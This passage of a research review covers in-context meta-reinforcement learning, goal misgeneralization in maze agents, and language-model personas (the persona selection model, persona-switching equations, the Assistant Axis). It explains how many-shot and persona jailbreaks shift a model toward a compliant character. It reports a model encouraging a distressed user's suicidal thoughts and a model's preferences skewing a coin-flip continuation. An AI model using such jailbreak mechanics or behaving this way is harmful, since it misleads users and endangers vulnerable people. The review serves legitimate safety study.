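In Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did somewhat worse than the baseline on the first attempt but much better by the third. Both methods used the same number of attempts per training update, though LaMer took about twice as long to train. In Minesweeper, a failed attempt reveals where some of the mines are. In Sokoban, the agent can see the whole puzzle from the start, so the gain there must come from learning from its mistakes, not from inferring a hidden task.

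LaMer did best with only reflections in its memory, solving 80.5 per cent of Minesweeper boards, compared with 69.5 per cent with only records of past attempts and 74.4 per cent with both. Unlike GPT-4, which had needed someone else to summarise its bandit results, LaMer learned to write its own summaries.

Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer on unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained on four types of chore and held out two, cooling an object and moving two objects. LaMer succeeded in 81.0 per cent of the cooling tasks and 50.2 per cent of the two-object tasks, compared with 58.1 and 36.0 per cent for ordinary RL. However, the training set included heating an object and moving a single one, so the agent could mostly recombine familiar chores.

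### New games

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, held out whole games. They trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, and tested them on mazes and on Mastermind, in which the player has to work out a hidden sequence. Their method, ORBIT, gives the agent three episodes with the same maze or hidden sequence, and the reward R is the number of episodes it wins. Training compares K = 4 runs of the same task:

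$$\hat A^{(k)}=R^{(k)}-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}R^{(j)}$$

If the runs win 0, 1, 1 and 2 episodes, their advantages are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Every action in a run gets that run's advantage, so a useful detour in a lost first episode gets as much credit as the winning moves in later episodes.

The table gives success rates in the third episode for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Game | Before training | Ordinary RL | ORBIT |
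|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

These figures cover only the third episode, so they are better evidence of learning than LaMer's, which count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. ORBIT's success rate rose with each episode in both games, while the rate for ordinary RL levelled off or declined. With 14 billion parameters, ORBIT matched GPT-5.2 on average across the two games.

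The prompt states the rules, so the agent does not have to work out which game it is playing, but it does have to learn a map or sequence it has never seen. It learns these mostly from observations, such as a wall to the left or the feedback on a guess, and less from the reward. The strategy for Mastermind may be partly familiar from Wordle, which also requires the player to find a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. This could explain why the gain over ordinary RL was so much larger in Mastermind than in the maze. In the maze, ORBIT explored only slightly more than ordinary RL after a first failure, visiting an average of 4.69 new positions compared with 4.11.

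### Opponents as hidden tasks

In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that had to infer its opponent's type. In tic-tac-toe, the opponents were a search program, players with favourite patterns and players that moved at random. In a simple form of poker, they were cautious, aggressive or in between. The agent played three games in a row against the same opponent and wrote a reflection after each game.

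MAGE rewards improvement. If R(τₙ) is the reward from game n, the training signal is

$$\mathcal{R}_n=R(\tau_n)-R(\tau_{n-1}),\qquad R(\tau_0)=0$$

A win scores 10 and a loss −10. Two losses followed by a win give score changes of −10, 0 and 20, which total 10, the same as three wins. Only the last game affects this plain sum, so the agent can lose earlier games without reducing the total while it studies its opponent. Yang and colleagues discounted later games by a factor of 0.6, so the first game still counts, with a weight of about 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

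MAGE succeeded 67.2 per cent of the time against the tic-tac-toe search program, ahead of LaMer at 60.2 and the best ordinary RL method at 41.4. In poker, ordinary RL did as well as MAGE, at 65.6 per cent, so knowing the opponent's type apparently brought no advantage there. Against a stronger, unseen tic-tac-toe search program, MAGE's share of draws rose from 81.2 to 100 per cent over the series. Perfect play guarantees at least a draw against any opponent, so the agent may have become better at defending without learning anything about this one. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the agent had identified its opponent.

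Their comparison also raises doubts about how reliable the gains from this kind of training are. In their tests, LaMer solved 70.3 per cent of Webshop tasks and ordinary RL solved 79.7 per cent, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found that LaMer did better. MAGE solved 100 per cent. The two groups used the same base model but different settings, including whether the model reasoned at length before acting, so the benefit of training across attempts may depend heavily on such details.

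MAGE's opponents resemble the hidden tasks in the gating formula, since each type of opponent requires a different policy and the agent has to infer the type from context. But only the agent's strategy changes with the opponent. In MAGE, LaMer and ORBIT, the prompt states the goal, so none of the three can show whether an inferred task also determines which goal a model pursues.

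## 2025–2026: reinforcement-learning agents outside their training tasks

An agent that gets only observations and rewards has to infer its goal, and its training tasks limit what it can infer. The inference can fail if the test task is new, if the task changes partway through, or if two different goals always earned the same reward in training.

The two Vintix agents adapt in context, but the maze agents in the studies of mistaken goals have *fixed policies*, which means that although they react to what they see, the rewards they receive after training do not change how they act.

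### New tasks for broadly trained agents

In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained one transformer on 87 tasks from four simulated domains. The tasks included walking with jointed bodies (MuJoCo), moving objects with a robot arm (Meta-World) or two robot hands (Bi-DexHands), and controlling industrial machinery (Industrial-Benchmark). They used algorithm distillation on histories made by noise distillation from skilled policies. The agent, also called Vintix, starts each test with an empty context and no label for its task. Scores are scaled so that 0 per cent matches random actions and 100 per cent matches the skilled policy.

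Vintix improved from episode to episode on its training tasks until it nearly matched the skilled policies. It also came close to them when the researchers changed gravity by 10 per cent, thickened the surrounding fluid, or used industrial settings of 80 to 100 after training on 0 to 75. New tasks were much harder. Vintix reached 47 per cent on unlocking a door with the robot arm, but did no better than random actions at picking an object from a bin. On two-handed tasks, it stayed at 31 per cent on opening a door inwards and did worse than random on a task with a kettle. The steady 31 per cent suggests that some skill carried over from training, but not that Vintix learned from its rewards.

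The training loss may have made exploration harder. Actions in these domains are continuous numbers, and Vintix learned to predict them with the smallest squared error. The best such prediction is an average:

$$\hat a(s,D)=\sum_\tau p(\tau\mid D)\,\bar a_\tau(s)$$

Here $\bar a_\tau(s)$ is the average recorded action in task τ. In the two-goal room, −1 is a step to the left and 1 is a step to the right. With even odds, the average is 0, so the robot stays in the middle and never finds out where the goal is, whereas posterior sampling would move it to one side.

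The successor, described by Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, samples its actions. It is a decision-pretrained transformer with 928 million parameters and 209 training tasks in ten domains. To produce an action, it starts from random numbers $x_0$ and moves them step by step towards an action. In training, it learns the direction of this movement from the skilled policy's action a*:

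$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(x_t,t,h)-(a^*-x_0)\big\|^2,\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,a^*$$

The vector h is the transformer's output for the current observation and context, and t runs from 0 to 1. Different starting numbers can lead to different actions, so the network can output a left move in some samples and a right move in others.

Polubarov and colleagues tested Vintix II on 46 held-out tasks, both with an empty context and with 2,500 steps of skilled demonstrations. The table gives the demonstration scores for eight of the domains.

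| Domain | What is new in the test | Tasks | Scores, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | Mixed weather for familiar buildings | 11 | 70 to 120 |
| Industrial-Benchmark | Higher values of one setting | 5 | 80 to 100 |
| CityLearn (energy in buildings) | Two later months | 4 | 80 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | Road layouts | 4 | 70 to 110 |
| Meta-World | Manipulations | 5 | 0, 0, 90, 100, 100 |
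| Kinetix (two-dimensional physics) | Bodies and obstacles | 6 | −10 to 100 |
| Bi-DexHands | Two-handed manipulations | 5 | −120 to 30 |
| HumEnv (humanoid movement) | Poses and movements | 3 | 0 to 20 |

Vintix II scored at least 70 per cent on every task with new weather, months, roads or settings. The other 19 tasks in the table required a new manipulation, body or movement, and it reached 90 per cent on only four of them. Without demonstrations, it reached 90 per cent on only one, a Kinetix task with a mechanical arm, and the training set contained three other arm tasks.

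The summary scores for each domain hide some of these failures because they leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. Vintix II has a summary score of 100 per cent with demonstrations on ControlGym, a set of control problems from engineering and physics. Yet on one of the three held-out ControlGym tasks, it did far worse than random actions when it started without demonstrations.

In Meta-World, demonstrations raised Vintix II's score from 10 to 100 per cent for inserting a hand into a hole and from 20 to 90 per cent for unlocking a door. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that the agent's ability to explore remains limited. This limitation may be partly due to its training contexts, which came from noisy versions of skilled policies. These policies break the compliance condition of Lee and colleagues, so Vintix II may use its own first actions as evidence about the task.

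The researchers also fixed an observation and sampled 100 actions with contexts of different lengths. The actions became more alike as the context grew from zero to 500 steps of demonstrations. This is consistent with posterior sampling, but also with an agent that copies demonstrations more closely as it sees more of them.

In their 2025 survey, Moeini and colleagues found a similar divide across many other agents. Several could find new goal positions or cope with altered friction, mass or target speed. On Procgen, a collection of 16 video games, agents struggled with held-out games, especially without expert demonstrations, and the progress made without demonstrations came from modified versions of the training games. Exceptions included an agent that trained on a simulated four-legged robot and then learned to balance a pole, and the bandit agents that coped when the good arms switched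 from odd-numbered to even-numbered ones. Moeini and colleagues conclude that larger models, longer training and more varied tasks all improve generalization, but that nobody has explained why recent agents generalize better than early ones.

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derived a limit on how much reward an agent can lose when it moves from its training tasks to different ones:

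$$\text{expected loss}\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{1-\gamma}\;+\;\text{terms for overfitting to the training tasks}$$

In this formula, D measures how much the two sets of tasks differ in their starting states, state changes and rewards. Adding more training tasks of the same kind does not reduce the D term. Unlike the factor C in the guarantee for decision-pretrained transformers, D can be finite for tasks that never occurred in training.

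The limit is loose, however. With rewards between 0 and 1, no agent can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, so the limit rules nothing out once D reaches 0.5. Changing a single reward probability from 0.9 to 0.1 already adds 1.76 per step to Liu's estimate of D. A related result for supervised meta-learning, which may be more useful in practice, is that extra training tasks bring little benefit when they are only weakly related to the target. The scores of Vintix II are consistent with this, as they were high where training included tasks closely related to the test task.

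### A task that changes midway

Even a familiar task can mislead an agent if it replaces another while evidence from the old task is still in the context. If the goal in the two-goal room moves after ten rewards on the left, a robot that assumes a fixed task needs ten more misses than rewards there to return to even odds. This takes 12.5 visits on average. Each visit earns an average of 0.1 rewards instead of the 0.9 available on the right, so the robot loses ten rewards on average.

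Now let the robot allow for a 5 per cent chance that the goal switches sides between visits. If p is its probability for the left after one visit, its probability before the next is

$$p'=0.95\,p+0.05\,(1-p)$$

It then applies Bayes' rule to the new result as usual. The table gives the odds for the left before the next visit.

| Evidence, all from visits to the left | Robot that assumes a fixed task | Robot that allows for switches |
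|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards | 3.5 billion to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Ten rewards, one miss | 387 million to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Ten rewards, two misses | 43 million to 1 | 1 to 4 |

The second robot changes sides after two misses. This is occasionally a mistake, because even when the goal has not moved, one pair of visits in a hundred gives two misses by chance.

In their July 2026 survey, Run and Ding call the first robot's problem *context inertia*. A longer context can worsen this problem by holding more outdated evidence. A model that imitates successful behaviour has a related problem, since its best old episodes become bad examples when the reward changes.

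The simplest remedy is for an agent to keep only recent experience, give older experience less weight, or start afresh when it detects a change. A robot that remembers only its last five visits would change sides after three misses. Language models tend to give more weight to recent examples, which is a fault when the task is fixed but could help when it changes. Forgetting is wasteful if an old task returns, so the survey also covers agents that store experience separately for each task and retrieve it when the task comes back. Retrieval can fail too, because an old episode may look just like the current situation but come from a time when a different action was best.

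Training can also teach an agent to discard outdated evidence. Run and Ding suggest contexts in which the same observations appear with different rewards before and after a change, so that the agent must rely on the newer ones. Training only on fixed tasks does not reward this. Vintix II's designers shuffled the context in training and removed the information about each step's position, which is sensible if the task is fixed. If the task changed, the agent would have little basis for preferring new evidence until the old steps dropped out of its context of about 4,000 steps.

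The survey includes few measurements showing which remedy works best. Run and Ding explain that researchers usually report average reward or performance on held-out tasks, and neither measures how quickly an agent recovers from a change. They propose comparing the same agent with its full history, with only recent history, and with a history cut exactly at the change. If the exact cut improves the agent's decisions, outdated evidence was part of the problem. They also warn against counting tests in which the task changes only between episodes and the context starts empty each time, because the agent then has no outdated evidence in its context.

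### Two goals that training never separated

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when nothing has changed since the task began and its situation looks familiar. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training. Langosco and colleagues, and separately Shah and colleagues, demonstrated it in deep reinforcement learning in 2022.

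*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates goal misgeneralization with a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that learned to go to the corner still finds its way there skilfully and ignores the cheese. This mouse has a fixed policy, so missing the cheese in one maze does not change what it does in the next.

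Would an agent that adapts in context correct itself? Put a lamp in the two-goal room, and in training always place it on the goal's side. Call the two possible goals R, "go to the rewarded side", and R̃, "go to the lamp". Bayes' rule gives their odds:

$$\frac{p(R\mid D)}{p(\tilde R\mid D)}=\frac{p(R)}{p(\tilde R)}\times\frac{p(D\mid R)}{p(D\mid\tilde R)}$$

Both goals predict the same rewards in every training record D, so the last factor is 1 and no record is evidence for one goal over the other. Representing the goals separately would not improve the network's training performance, and the network learns a single task in which the lamp marks the goal.

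In the test, the lamp is on the left and the goal is on the right. The robot goes to the lamp and gets no reward. In training, one in ten visits to the lamp also went unrewarded, and going back was still the best response, so a perfectly trained robot keeps going back however many times it goes unrewarded. An observer who had considered both goals would soon see which one the rewards support. But the robot's network can only infer which training task it is in, and that does not settle which goal to pursue.

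Including a few training tasks that separate the goals would make the inference possible. If the goal is opposite the lamp in 1 per cent of training tasks, three unrewarded visits to the lamp make the other side the better choice, just as three rewards outweighed a prior of 0.01 in the original room. The network still has to learn to do this, and the incentive is small because always following the lamp reduces average reward by only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 per visit. Training may therefore stop before it removes the habit.

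### Training where the agent loses most

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this last point. They call a situation *distinguishing* if a policy that is ideal for the unintended goal can fall more than some amount C short of the best true reward there. Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mix of situations. If the share of distinguishing situations in the mix is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates, a policy that fully pursues the unintended goal can pass as good enough.

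For example, suppose total reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so a training process that accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best can accept this one. If 90 per cent of the mazes it faces after training are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the mouse may lose more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The theorem proves that such a policy can exist, but not that training will find it.

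The second theorem concerns *minimax regret* training, in which an adversary picks the situations where the agent loses most compared with the best policy. For a policy π in a situation θ, that loss is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

where V is the expected true reward. Training looks for the policy whose largest loss is smallest. If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy is best in every maze and has a loss of zero everywhere. Any policy within 0.02 of that ideal therefore loses at most 0.02 in each maze, and so also in any mix of them. The mouse that goes to the corner does not qualify, because the adversary would keep moving the cheese.

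Selecting mazes for high regret rather than low reward matters because an adversary seeking low reward could pick a maze in which the cheese is out of reach, where the agent has nothing to learn. No policy can do better in that maze, so its regret is zero and an adversary seeking high regret would avoid it.

The guarantee assumes that the adversary can create the distinguishing situations and that the reward in them is correct. If the lamp and the goal are on the same side in every room the designers can build, the adversary cannot create a room that separates them. The guarantee also weakens when the task is hidden, because even the best agent then has some regret. On its first visit to the original room, for example, the robot can expect only 0.5 instead of 0.9.

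In experiments with randomly generated grid worlds, training on a fixed mix of layouts produced goal misgeneralization. Existing methods that approximate the adversary made it less common, and the more advanced methods worked better. None found the ideal policy in every case, so some agents still pursued the wrong goal.

### How training history decides between goals

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines what determines the goal an agent pursues when training leaves it open. The agents have fixed policies and move through small mazes that contain one object, such as a red cross, choosing each move from an image of the maze. An agent trained only on red crosses might learn to seek red things, crosses or both, since all three earn the same reward in training.

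The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, producing 96 more. They tested all 108 in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first in 100 attempts. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

Although nothing in training had required the agents to choose between objects, their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted the agent's choices from the difference:

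$$P(\text{A before B})=\sigma(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, and the cross had the strongest effect. Brown and Young connect this to a known tendency of image-processing networks to generalize by shape, so the preference came from the network as well as from the reward.

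After training on a second object, agents also still valued features of the first, even when the two objects shared none. The second stage's mazes did not contain the first object, so the training did not discourage agents from valuing its features. If the objects did share a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the second object's new feature. For example, an agent that already seeks crosses will find a black cross without learning anything about black. The order of the two stages could therefore affect an agent's final preferences.

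Brown and Young built a model to predict these preferences from the training history alone. It replaces the network with a few numbers that represent what the agent values. At each simulated training stage, the model adjusts these numbers to make reaching the current goal more likely, starting from where the previous stage left them. It predicted the agents' choices well, including for types of training history that were not used to fit it.

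## 2025–2026: a language model's persona as something inferred from context

Language models, like Brown and Young's maze agents, are trained in stages. Pretraining teaches a network to continue text of every kind. *Post-training* then adjusts its weights on conversations between a user and an AI assistant, favouring replies that are helpful, accurate and harmless. The maze agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second one, and in February 2026 Marks and colleagues proposed that something similar happens in language models. In their *persona selection model*, the network learns to simulate characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, *the Assistant*, which is the character users talk to.

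### How post-training selects a character

At the end of pretraining, the network gives some probability to many possible Assistants, such as helpful, rude or manipulative ones. Each post-training conversation raises the probability of the characters that would have given that reply and lowers the probability of the others. What remains is still a distribution, so the text of a particular conversation can shift it further. Marks and colleagues state this in words. As a formula, with c for a character, T for the post-training conversations and D for the context, it would be

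$$p(c\mid T,D)\;\propto\;p(c)\;p(T\mid c)\;p(D\mid c)$$

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. In a *many-shot jailbreak*, a user fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests. According to Marks and colleagues, this works because each exchange is evidence that the Assistant is a character who complies. Suppose post-training leaves odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of an Assistant that refuses over one that complies, and each exchange favours the compliant character by 4 to 1. Five exchanges bring the odds to about even, and ten make the compliant character about 1,000 times more probable than the one that refuses.

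Treating post-training as a factor in Bayes' rule is partly an analogy, because training changes weights through small corrections that need not follow that rule. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support the strict version of this view, in which training only updates probabilities.

They credit the general idea to Andreas's account of inferred authors and to the work of Hubinger, Shanahan, Byrnes and the pseudonymous writers janus and nostalgebraist. Janus had described language models as simulators that can play any character. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the newer account adds that, after post-training, the Assistant has a privileged place among the roles a model can play.

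Some of the evidence comes from how training generalises. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, even though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A network that models the Assistant as a character can use facts about that character. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model broadly harmful, also fits this account.

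AI assistants sometimes describe themselves in ways that their developers had no reason to train. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. This suggests that the network fills gaps in the Assistant's character with material from fiction about AI. It is not evidence that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers' opening words had already introduced one.

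Inside the network, the Assistant shares many features with other characters. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained network usually still work after post-training. When researchers activate features that respond to sarcasm or secrecy in human writing, the Assistant becomes sarcastic or secretive. Post-training adds some new features, less than 1 per cent in one measurement, often for behaviours such as refusing a request. Marks and colleagues warn that new features may be harder to interpret than old ones, and therefore easier to overlook.

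Few observations could refute the account if human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour counts as a poor performance. For example, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, answered that it does not, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that this was a failed attempt by the network to portray a consistent Assistant. That explanation may be right, but successful predictions of new results would be better evidence for the account, because most of the results they cite were known before they published.

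### Does anything besides the Assistant have goals?

If the persona selection model is complete, anyone who understands the Assistant's goals understands the whole system's goals. Marks and colleagues leave open whether it is complete and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is a *shoggoth*, an alien creature that has its own goals and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves them. At the other, the network is like an *operating system* that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no goals.

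A third possibility is a *router*, a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to make Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system deceives its users even though neither character is lying. In the gating formula, only the prior and the evidence determine how much weight each character gets. A router can instead choose a character to produce an effect that training rewarded. Studying the characters one by one would not reveal this.

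Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most goal-directed behaviour to come from characters. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the network already has, and reusing a simulated character is an easy way to produce the replies that training rewards. But reinforcement learning can also create goal-directed behaviour in a network not trained on text, as it did in RL² and the maze agents. The more reinforcement learning post-training includes, the more it could create goals that belong to no character. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less useful that year, but they think it could become so.

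In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user. The user said they would give Claude a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides, the post-trained network strongly favoured whichever result led to the task Claude preferred, while the pretrained network typically gave both results about the same probability.

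If the network gates the Assistant's preferences by speaker, they should have little influence on this text, because the user is speaking. Dumas suggests that the Assistant has some power over the network that simulates it. Marks and colleagues offer other explanations. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own, it may predict that events will turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes. The experiment did not measure whom the network represents as the speaker, which researchers would also need to do to establish leakage.

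Context can still stop a model from acting as the Assistant. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were a line in a programming notebook's data file, rather than writing a poem. Marks and colleagues count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because a network with its own fixed goals would be expected to show them in such text too. In a shorter summary, *Persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the account captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete or will remain accurate.

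### Predicting when the persona changes

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues derived an equation for how many examples it takes to change a model's persona. They used questionnaires for five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each questionnaire had 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The answer that matched the persona was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model could not succeed by always giving the same answer.

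The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, each with a reply from the Assistant that matched the persona. The researchers then measured the probability of a matching answer to a new question. Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

They also used *activation steering*, which changes a network's internal activations while it runs. They averaged the activations for answers matching the persona, subtracted the average for the opposite answers, and added the difference, multiplied by a strength m, to the activations at one layer. A negative m pushes the model away from the persona.

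The equation starts from Bayes' rule. Let c be the persona, c′ everything else and x the examples. In logarithms, the odds are a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, a fixed number b. The second is the evidence. For an ideal reasoner with N independent and equally informative examples, it would grow in proportion to N. However, language models gain less from later examples, and earlier work had found that the loss on the nth example falls roughly as n to the power −α. If the evidence from each example shrinks at the same rate, the total is approximately

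$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}A\,n^{-\alpha}\;\approx\;\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

With α = 0.5, the first 16 examples count for as much as the next 48. This discount on later examples comes from measured learning curves, and Bayes' rule does not require it.

For steering, the researchers assume that the network represents the persona as a direction d in its activations v, and that the log odds rise in proportion to how far v points along d. Adding m·d then gives

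$$k\,d^\top(v+m\,d)=k\,d^\top v+m\,k\lVert d\rVert^2$$

where k is a constant. The last term does not depend on v, so steering shifts the log odds by the same amount in every context, just as a change in the prior would. Writing a for k‖d‖² and adding the three parts gives

$$\text{log odds}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero, at

$$N^*=\Big(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

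In a hypothetical case with b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the switch comes at 4² = 16 examples without steering, and at 3² = 9 if steering adds 1 to the log odds.

| Examples | Probability of the persona, no steering | Probability with a·m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The same intervention raises the probability by 3 percentage points with no examples and by 23 points with nine or 16. A test without examples could therefore make a change to the network look harmless even though it has brought the model much closer to switching.

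For each model and persona, the researchers fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to 725 measurements, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts. They tested the equation on steering strengths left out of the fit. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values averaged 0.98 for probabilities and was 0.97 for switching points. The results for Qwen and Gemma were similar, although the correlation for Qwen's switching points was somewhat lower (0.91). The equation also worked for Llama 3.1 70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

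The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits that the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science. It also failed under very strong steering, when the answers approached even odds regardless of how many examples the prompt contained. A change in the prior would not have this effect, so steering acts like a change in the prior only over a limited range.

Each measurement was an average over 100 random sequences of examples, so it doesn't show how the model switches within a single sequence. If the model switched abruptly in every sequence but at different points, the average would still rise gradually. The equation also allows only two possibilities, the target persona and everything else. A test with three sentiment labels gave a correlation of 0.96, but it also compared only two hypotheses, the normal labels and one rearrangement of them.

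A model that answers "yes" or "no" as a narcissist would is also not necessarily pursuing a narcissist's goals. For personas that post-training suppresses, a model could do well by learning to give the opposite of its usual answer, without representing a character. The equation also treats the probability of a matching answer as the model's belief in the persona, so it cannot be used to detect leakage.

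### A direction for the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a way to measure a model's persona from its internal activations. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. Another language model judged whether the answers were in character. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the in-character answers to get a single vector.

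They then looked for the directions in which these vectors varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like evaluator and consultant. The default Assistant was almost at the evaluator and consultant end of this range, but nearer the middle on the other main directions. The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* as the default Assistant's average vector minus the average vector of the fully played roles.

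Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt other personas. When asked to act as an economist, Qwen normally still described itself as a language model, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering pretrained networks towards the Assistant end of the same axis produced more speakers who resembled therapists and consultants. This supports the persona selection model, because it suggests that the Assistant draws on human characters the network learned before post-training.

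Lu and colleagues next followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to the Assistant persona during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it when the conversation was about the user's emotional problems or whether the model might be conscious. In ordinary text, the person who answers someone in distress is more often a friend than a consultant, so this drift may reflect a reasonable inference about who would speak next.

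The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on the model's previous position. But in the questionnaire experiments, evidence built up over dozens of examples. These results are compatible if recent text has more influence than earlier text, or if the latest message already reflects much of the conversation.

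Drift away from the Assistant persona can also reverse. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a jailbreak that made it play a broker of illegal trading tips, which moved it far from the Assistant. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but after this return it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

A model's distance from the Assistant only moderately predicts harmful answers. The researchers put Qwen in different roles and then asked it harmful questions. Qwen very rarely gave harmful answers when it was near the Assistant end of the axis, but the correlation between position and harmful answers was only about 0.4 to 0.5. The axis measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant, but not which character has replaced it. For example, Qwen was about equally far from the Assistant when playing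 an angel or a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here h is the activation vector, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along that axis. If the threshold τ is 10 and the position is 4, capping adds 6 in the direction of the Assistant. If the position is 12, capping changes nothing. Ordinary steering would add the same amount in both cases.

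The researchers set the threshold near the Assistant's average position and applied the cap to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Without the cap, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, so many would still work with it. In one conversation, Llama encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the cap, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The cap changes the model's behaviour but does not correct whatever inference led it away from the Assistant.

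### A threshold that fits only English

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the search for the axis in 31 languages. They used Qwen3-32B with translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. They compared each axis with the English one by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish and averaged 0.74. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.97 and two Swahili runs 0.89, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences.

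Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less like the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62 despite its large amount of text. Under the persona selection model, the axes may differ because texts in different languages describe different kinds of assistant. Yoo and colleagues could not test this because they did not have Qwen's training data.

The capping threshold set for English did not carry over to the other 30 languages. The researchers measured the model's default position on the English axis in each language, and only English was above the threshold. In the other languages, the cap would alter the model even when it was behaving normally. The researchers did not apply the cap, so its effect on those answers is unknown.

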